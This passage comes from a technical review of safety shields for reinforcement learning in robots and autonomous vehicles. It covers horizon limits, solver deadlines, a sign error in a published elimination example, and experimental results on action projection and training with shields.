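The horizon is less of a problem for the racecar. Its top speed is 0.5 metres per second, and in the model its speed controller brings it almost to rest within half a second, so a horizon of 2 seconds is easily long enough for it to stop.

Krasowski and colleagues state the missing condition in their Proposition 1. They call a state provably safe if it has at least one verified action, and they verify an action only if every state it can lead to is safe and also has a verified action. By induction, a system that starts in a provably safe state has a sequence of safe actions until the end of its task. Kochdumper's basic shield checks for collisions within the horizon but does not check that a safe action will exist at the next step, so Proposition 1 does not apply to it.

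Kochdumper and colleagues offer two remedies for the finite horizon. One of them, the fail-safe planner, works only if a safe manoeuvre is still available. A planner that takes control 16 metres from the obstacle cannot help, so before each action the system must verify that a fail-safe manoeuvre will remain possible. Krasowski describes similar driving methods, which require the car to remain in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. If these methods cannot verify any of the agent's options, they brake or follow the car ahead at a safe distance.

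The other remedy is to end every plan at rest, as the trajectory safeguard of Shao and colleagues does. Only the three-dimensional drone experiment, one of four with Kochdumper's shield, uses such plans. For the car at 30 metres per second, the horizon would have to be at least 3.75 seconds, which would make traffic prediction much less precise. If the vehicle ahead may brake at 8 m/s², its position is uncertain by 2.6 metres after 0.8 seconds, but by 56 metres after 3.75 seconds. Standing still is also unsafe in some places, such as the middle of a motorway.

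Action projection can make a dead end more likely. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting an action onto the edge of the safe set often leaves only a small safe set at the next step. They also found that several unsafe proposals in a row quickly make the set very small. They suggest projecting to a point somewhat inside the safe set instead.

The shield can also fail to find an action it can approve when a safe one exists, because its calculations are conservative. Kochdumper and colleagues identify four sources of this conservatism. The computed reachable set is larger than the true one. The error bound covers the region that all permitted actions can reach, even though the machine will carry out only one of them. Pushing each face of an obstacle outwards enlarges its corners more than the uncertainty requires. The shield also searches only one type of control law, such as a constant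 action, so it misses safe plans of other types.

They state that all of these errors can be made arbitrarily small, because shorter time steps and smaller sets tighten the reachable set, an exact calculation can replace the enlarged corners, and a plan with enough segments can approximate any control law. Each improvement requires more computation. A plan with many segments can approximate any action fixed in advance as a function of time, but it cannot respond to noise. In the earlier example of a vehicle that noise pushes off course, feedback helps but extra segments would not. The claim is therefore too broad for systems with disturbances, unless the plan also includes suitable feedback.

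### The computation must finish in time

The machine keeps moving while the shield is computing. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds, so a proof that starts from its old position no longer applies when the corrected action arrives.

Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard solution, in which the engineer reserves a fixed amount of computing time, say 0.1 seconds. The shield computes all states the machine could be in at the end of that time under its current action, then plans from this set. If the solver misses the deadline, the machine continues with the last approved plan or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre. In the driving experiment, an approved plan has 0.4 seconds left when the next one is due, so it can cover a short delay but not repeated failures.

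The deadline has to allow for the slowest calculations, but Kochdumper and colleagues report only average solving times, such as 0.14 seconds for the racecar. That average could come from 99 calculations that take 0.1 seconds each and one that takes 4.1 seconds. The slow calculations may well occur in dangerous situations, because nearby obstacles add constraints and combinations for the solver to consider.

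The paper presents reserved computing time as an option but does not report using it in the experiments. Krasowski, whose dissertation includes the shield, writes that "our approaches assume that computations happen instantaneously". For future work, Krasowski proposes anytime verification, which can be interrupted and still return a usable result, and tests on more physical systems, because most of the evaluation took place in simulation.

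### The robot's shape and an error in Example 4

So far the guarantee has concerned a single point, but a car can hit an obstacle with its corner while its centre is well clear. Let (x₁, x₂) be the position of the car's centre and ψ its orientation. A point on the body that lies d₁ ahead of the centre and d₂ to its left is then at

(x₁ + d₁ cos ψ − d₂ sin ψ, x₂ + d₁ sin ψ + d₂ cos ψ)

The racecar is 0.51 metres long and 0.31 metres wide, so the body coordinate d₁ runs from −0.255 to 0.255 and d₂ from −0.155 to 0.155. The shield encloses the sine and cosine in polynomials with error bounds and computes the set of all points the body could occupy. The two body coordinates become additional factors in the safety constraints.

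An action is safe only if its constraints hold for every point on the body. The shield could treat the additional factors as noise, which is valid but often very conservative because the body is much larger than the measurement error. Kochdumper and colleagues prefer to eliminate them with Fourier-Motzkin elimination, a method for removing variables from a system of inequalities. Their Example 4 starts from the constraint

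α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₁²α₃ ≤ 1.5 for all α₃ between −1 and 1

where α₃ represents the position on the body. The terms with α₃ add up to (1 + α₁²)α₃. Since 1 + α₁² is always positive, the worst case is α₃ = 1, and the constraint is equivalent to

α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5

The paper instead prints two conditions, α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.5 and −α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2.5. The factors (0, 1) satisfy both, although the left-hand side of the original constraint then reaches 2, above the limit of 1.5. The factors (0, 0) violate the first condition, although the left-hand side of the original constraint never exceeds 1 there.

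The mistake arises because Fourier-Motzkin elimination finds the values of α₁ and α₂ for which *at least one* α₃ satisfies the inequalities, rather than those for which every α₃ does. For a robot, this would mean that at least one point on the body avoids the obstacle. The method combines each lower bound on α₃ with each upper bound. In the example, this gives only the condition with 2.5, which is correct for the existence of such an α₃. The inequality with 0.5 comes from comparing two upper bounds, which is not a step of the method, and the comparison points the wrong way for a condition that must hold for every α₃.

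The constraint is linear in α₃, so its largest value is at one end of the interval. For the repair, it is enough to require the constraint to hold at both α₃ = 1 and α₃ = −1. This gives the two printed conditions with the sign of the first one corrected. Alternatively, an implementer can use Fourier-Motzkin elimination to find all values for which some α₃ violates the constraint, and exclude them.

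The journal version of March 2023 contains the same inequality as the 2022 preprint, and no correction appears to have been published. The error is in a printed example, so the public code on Code Ocean may not contain it, and the experiments may still have been safe. The driving experiment accounts for the car's shape, and the shielded car had no collisions in 2,000 scenarios. That would be surprising if the program reversed such constraints, because it would then reject harmless actions and accept dangerous ones. Anyone who reuses the code can test the elimination routine on Example 4, where it should accept (0, 0) and reject (0, 1).

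Even with correct formulas, the shield needs the small numerical margin mentioned earlier, because the projected action usually lies exactly on the edge of the safe set. When Krasowski and colleagues tested action projection, numerical errors sometimes kept the solver from finding a solution, so they recommend keeping a previous plan or a fail-safe controller as a backup.

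## Experiments and the cost in performance

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield on one real vehicle and three simulated ones. Only the two-dimensional drone test includes an agent trained with this shield in place. In the other tests, the shield corrects an agent that had already finished training.

| Test | State variables | Precomputed reachable sets | Average solving time | Agent trained with this shield |
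|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1tenth racecar (real) | 5 | 5 | 0.14 s | No |
| Driving in traffic | 4 | 60 | 0.043 s | No |
| Drone in two dimensions | 6 | 256 | 0.004 s | One of three agents |
| Drone in three dimensions | 10 | 1 | Not reported | No |

### The racecar

The racecar's agent learned on four maps that differed slightly from the real test course. It observed the car's state, the lidar measurements and the position of the goal. On the test course, the agent alone drove into the obstacle, but with the shield the car went around it and reached the goal.

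The shield ran on the car's six-core processor and started each new plan as soon as the previous one was ready. At top speed, the car travels 7 centimetres in the average solving time. The test therefore shows that a small on-board computer can run the method with real sensors while the car moves slowly. The test does not establish a failure rate, because Kochdumper and colleagues show one path with the shield and one without, and do not report how many runs they made.

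Tests on physical machines are unusual in this field. Krasowski and colleagues mark only a handful of the 47 works in their survey as including such a test. The 2026 study of spacecraft reorientation, whose filter uses a control barrier function, relied on simulation.

### Driving in traffic

The driving test uses 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of motion-planning problems for autonomous cars. The simulated car has the dimensions of a BMW 320i. The agent observes the car's state, its distances to the goal and to the edges of the lane and road, and the states of nearby vehicles.

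| Agent | Collisions | Goals reached | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| With shield | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
| With shield and constraint grouping | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

In one scenario, the unshielded agent changes lanes too early and hits a truck. The shielded agent waits until there is room, changes lanes and reaches its goal.

The fall from ten collisions to none is unlikely to be luck. If the shield made no difference, each collision would be equally likely to happen with or without it, and the chance that all ten happened without it would be 1 in 1,024. The true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 0.15%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence after no collisions in 2,000 independent scenarios. Scenarios recorded on the same stretch of road are not fully independent, which would make the limit higher. A stronger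 claim has to depend on the proof, which here covers only 0.8 seconds at a time.

The car also reached its goal in 18 more scenarios with the shield than without it, so the shield did not make it too cautious to complete its task. The ten avoided collisions can explain at most ten of these. At least eight came from scenarios in which the unshielded car neither crashed nor reached its goal, and Kochdumper and colleagues do not explain this improvement. With constraint grouping, the car reached its goal in one fewer scenario. They attribute this to the greater conservatism of grouping, but the difference is too small to support that explanation. Grouping had a clearer effect on solving time, which it reduced by 19%.

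### Learning with the shield

The two-dimensional drone weighs 27 grams and moves in a vertical plane. Its task is to follow a path that runs partly through a forbidden region, so it cannot follow the path perfectly and stay safe. Kochdumper and colleagues trained a baseline agent with no information about the forbidden region, an agent penalized for entering it, and an agent that learned with the shield.

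The baseline agent and the shielded agent both converged after 400,000 training steps, while the agent with the penalty needed 2 million. Only the shielded agent never violated the constraint during training.

After training, both the agent with the penalty and the baseline agent without the shield entered the forbidden region. Adding the shield kept the baseline agent out, but the agent trained with the shield flew a smoother path.

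This is the paper's best evidence for using the shield in training, though it comes from a single task. The paper does not give the size of the penalty or the number of training runs, and a different penalty might have worked better. The convex safe region also made learning easier.

### The comparison with the trajectory safeguard

The three-dimensional drone has to fly through a tunnel 100 metres long containing randomly placed boxes. Kochdumper and colleagues took the trained agent of Shao and colleagues and compared their shield with the trajectory safeguard in 100 tunnels. Both intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps, or 88%. The average correction was 1.13 metres per second with Kochdumper's shield, 7% less than the 1.22 with the safeguard.

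Both methods intervened the same number of times, which suggests that they received the same sequence of states. If so, the test compares single corrections rather than complete flights. Kochdumper and colleagues write that smaller corrections improve the agent's chances of completing its task, but they do not report how many flights reached the end of the tunnel with either method.

The test also leaves out two of the shield's main advantages because it uses the safeguard's simplified motion model instead of the drone's original nonlinear equations. In that model, the position at any given time depends linearly on the chosen peak velocities, so there is little curvature for polynomial zonotopes to capture. The smaller correction probably comes mostly from replacing random sampling with optimisation.

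An agent that needs correction in 88% of its steps has not learned to propose safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues list Shao and colleagues' safeguard among those used in training without a penalty for corrections. If this agent was trained that way, it received the reward for the corrected action no matter how unsafe its own proposal was.

### Action aliasing

Suppose an action is a single number, every value up to 1 is safe, and the best action is 0.8. Projection turns proposals of 1.2 and 5 into the same action, 1. Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that 1.2 is closer to a good action. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

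The effect is worst for proposals far from the safe set. Many agents choose actions at random around a mean, and training shifts that mean towards the actions that received more reward. With a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of the proposals fall below 1, so the agent can discover that 0.8 is better. With a mean of 5, projection changes practically every proposal to 1, so the agent can't compare the rewards of different actions.

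When an action has several components, projection removes the differences between unsafe actions perpendicular to the edge of the safe set but preserves those along it. At a corner, it can remove all differences. For example, if two components may each be at most 1, projection maps every proposed action in which both exceed 1 to (1, 1).

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared distance, the agent loses 0.004 points for proposing 1.2 and 1.6 points for proposing 5. This encourages it to make proposals closer to the safe set. Kochdumper and colleagues mention that reflecting corrections in the reward can help, and Krasowski and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the shield, list the shield as trained with such a penalty. The good result on the two-dimensional drone may therefore depend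 partly on the penalty.

### Projection against replacement

Krasowski and colleagues compared action projection with replacement and masking on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. None of the methods allowed a safety violation, while agents without a safety method still committed violations after training converged.

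On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection and required fewer interventions. A penalty for corrections improved both methods and raised their average reward above that of the unshielded agents. Without it, projection did much worse than replacement. These results, the complicated implementation and the numerical failures described earlier led Krasowski and colleagues to advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

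This seems to contradict the argument that projection is better because it preserves more of the agent's plan, but a learning agent may not yet have a plan worth preserving. Random replacement makes it try actions from throughout the safe set, instead of repeatedly trying those at the edge as it does under projection. The tasks also favour replacement. The safe states surround the position the agent is trying to hold, so a random safe action rarely does much harm, unlike in the earlier steering example.

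The benchmark used affine constraints, which are linear apart from a constant term, and did not test Kochdumper's shield. Its results are a good reason to use a penalty when training with projection, but they are weaker evidence about which method suits a trained agent in traffic.

### Shielding the environment or the policy

There are two ways to include a projection in training. An engineer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes an action and observes only what happens after the correction. This requires no change to the learning algorithm. Alternatively, the engineer can make the projection the last layer of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the corrected action.

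Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases, provided the safe set is convex. Even the individual training updates are identical for algorithms, such as A2C, that choose actions at random and estimate the value of states rather than of individual actions. The proof does not cover proximal policy optimisation, which Kochdumper and colleagues used, because that algorithm modifies the basic update.

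The two approaches differ for agents that always choose the same action in the same state. If the shield belongs to the environment, the agent's *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action, should learn that 1.2 and 5 are equally good. A perfect critic assigns the same value to every action beyond the limit, so it gives the agent no direction for improvement there, but a real critic's errors can leave a useful slope. If the shield belongs to the policy, the corrected action stays at 1 when the proposal changes from 5 to 4.9, so its derivative with respect to the proposal is exactly zero.

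Experiments with TD3, an algorithm that trains agents of this kind, agree with the analysis. The table gives the average returns that Markgraf and colleagues report; values closer to zero are better. The columns with a remedy show the best result among the settings they tried.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
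| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, shielding the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs did not converge. Two remedies corrected this. One adds the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action directly to the training loss, which pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. The other, which Markgraf and colleagues introduce, trains a second critic to predict all future penalties, so it can move proposals into the interior. The second critic did better on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, where good actions are often safe anyway. The distance term did better in navigation, where an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal and the best safe action is usually on the edge.

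The returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 points in navigation, so small differences in the table mean little. Training through the shield took about 3 to 12 times as long as training that treated it as part of the environment.

The effect of the penalty depends heavily on its weight. With A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved the average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. In navigation, a weight of 1 reduced the return from −19 to −50 and even raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100. A penalty can therefore make performance worse, so an engineer has to tune it for each task.

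### When the safe set has a gap

These results assume a convex safe set, but Kochdumper's shield also allows sets with gaps. In the earlier steering example, the safe angles run from −0.3 to −0.1 and from 0.2 to 0.3 radians. The middle of the gap is 0.05, so projection changes a proposed angle of 0.04 to −0.1 and one of 0.06 to 0.2. The proposals differ by only 0.02 radians, but the executed actions differ by 0.3 and send the car around opposite sides of the obstacle.

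For a trained agent, this means that a small change in the sensor readings can switch the side on which it passes. For a learning agent, the reward is flat on each side of 0.05 and jumps at that value. If the agent's proposals vary slightly around 0.05, it sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right.

A penalty for corrections does not solve this problem, because it is largest in the middle of the gap and pushes each proposal towards the nearer side. If the agent proposes 0.04 but the better route starts at 0.2, the penalty pushes the proposal away from it. Making the shield part of the policy does not help either, because a derivative describes only small changes, not the jump. Kochdumper and colleagues did not test learning in such a case, since the only agent they trained with the shield had a convex safe region.

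### Learning from a differentiable simulator

Some newer algorithms calculate directly how the reward changes with the action instead of estimating this from trial and error. They need a differentiable simulator and reward function. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine such an algorithm with safety shields. They represent all sets as closed, convex sets and assume that a safe action always exists.

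Projection is awkward here because the gradient has to be calculated through the shield. Walter and colleagues prove that projecting an unsafe action always removes at least one direction from the gradient. If the whole gradient points in that direction, training stays stuck. They restore the missing direction by adding the squared size of the correction to the training objective.

They also test the *ray mask*, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set. Suppose the permitted actions run from −5 to 5 and the safe ones from −1 to 1. The simplest ray mask divides each proposal by 5, so 5 becomes 1 and 1.2 becomes 0.24. Different proposals remain different, which removes the aliasing. But the mask also changes safe actions, turning 0.8 into 0.16. A curved version changes them less, turning 0.8 into about 0.66.

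Walter and colleagues report that training with their modified shields performed as well as or better than unsafe training on three simulated tasks. They also warn against adding a shield only after training, because the agent may have come to rely on unsafe actions without learning an alternative. Three of Kochdumper's four tests add the shield this way. The driving results show that this approach can work well, at least when the agent already avoids collisions in 99.5% of scenarios.

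### Whether safety must cost performance

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a shield need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach. Their proof requires a perfect filter, which changes an action if and only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Because such a filter leaves every safe action available, the best policy behind it is as good as the best policy that never violates safety.

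The theorem also assumes that training starts inside this largest safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change with time. It describes the result if the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy, but gives no bound on how long this takes. Action aliasing can still slow an agent's learning or trap it at a poor solution.

Oh and colleagues trained a small car in simulation on two tasks, with five runs per method. One of their filters simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepts the action only if the car can reach a safe state such as standstill. It allowed no violations, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of two methods without a filter. The filter replaces unsafe actions with the fallback manoeuvre, so the experiment supports the theorem but provides little evidence about projection.

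Kochdumper's shield does not meet the conditions. Its basic version accepts some actions that lead to dead ends and rejects some that are safe. If the best safe action is 0.95 but the shield can prove safety only up to 0.9, training cannot recover the difference. Moving obstacles violate the requirement that nothing changes with time, unless the state includes them and their behaviour follows fixed probabilities.

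Oh and colleagues list the shield among methods that do not guarantee optimal performance. The size of the performance loss is unknown because none of the four experiments compares a shielded agent with the best possible safe controller.
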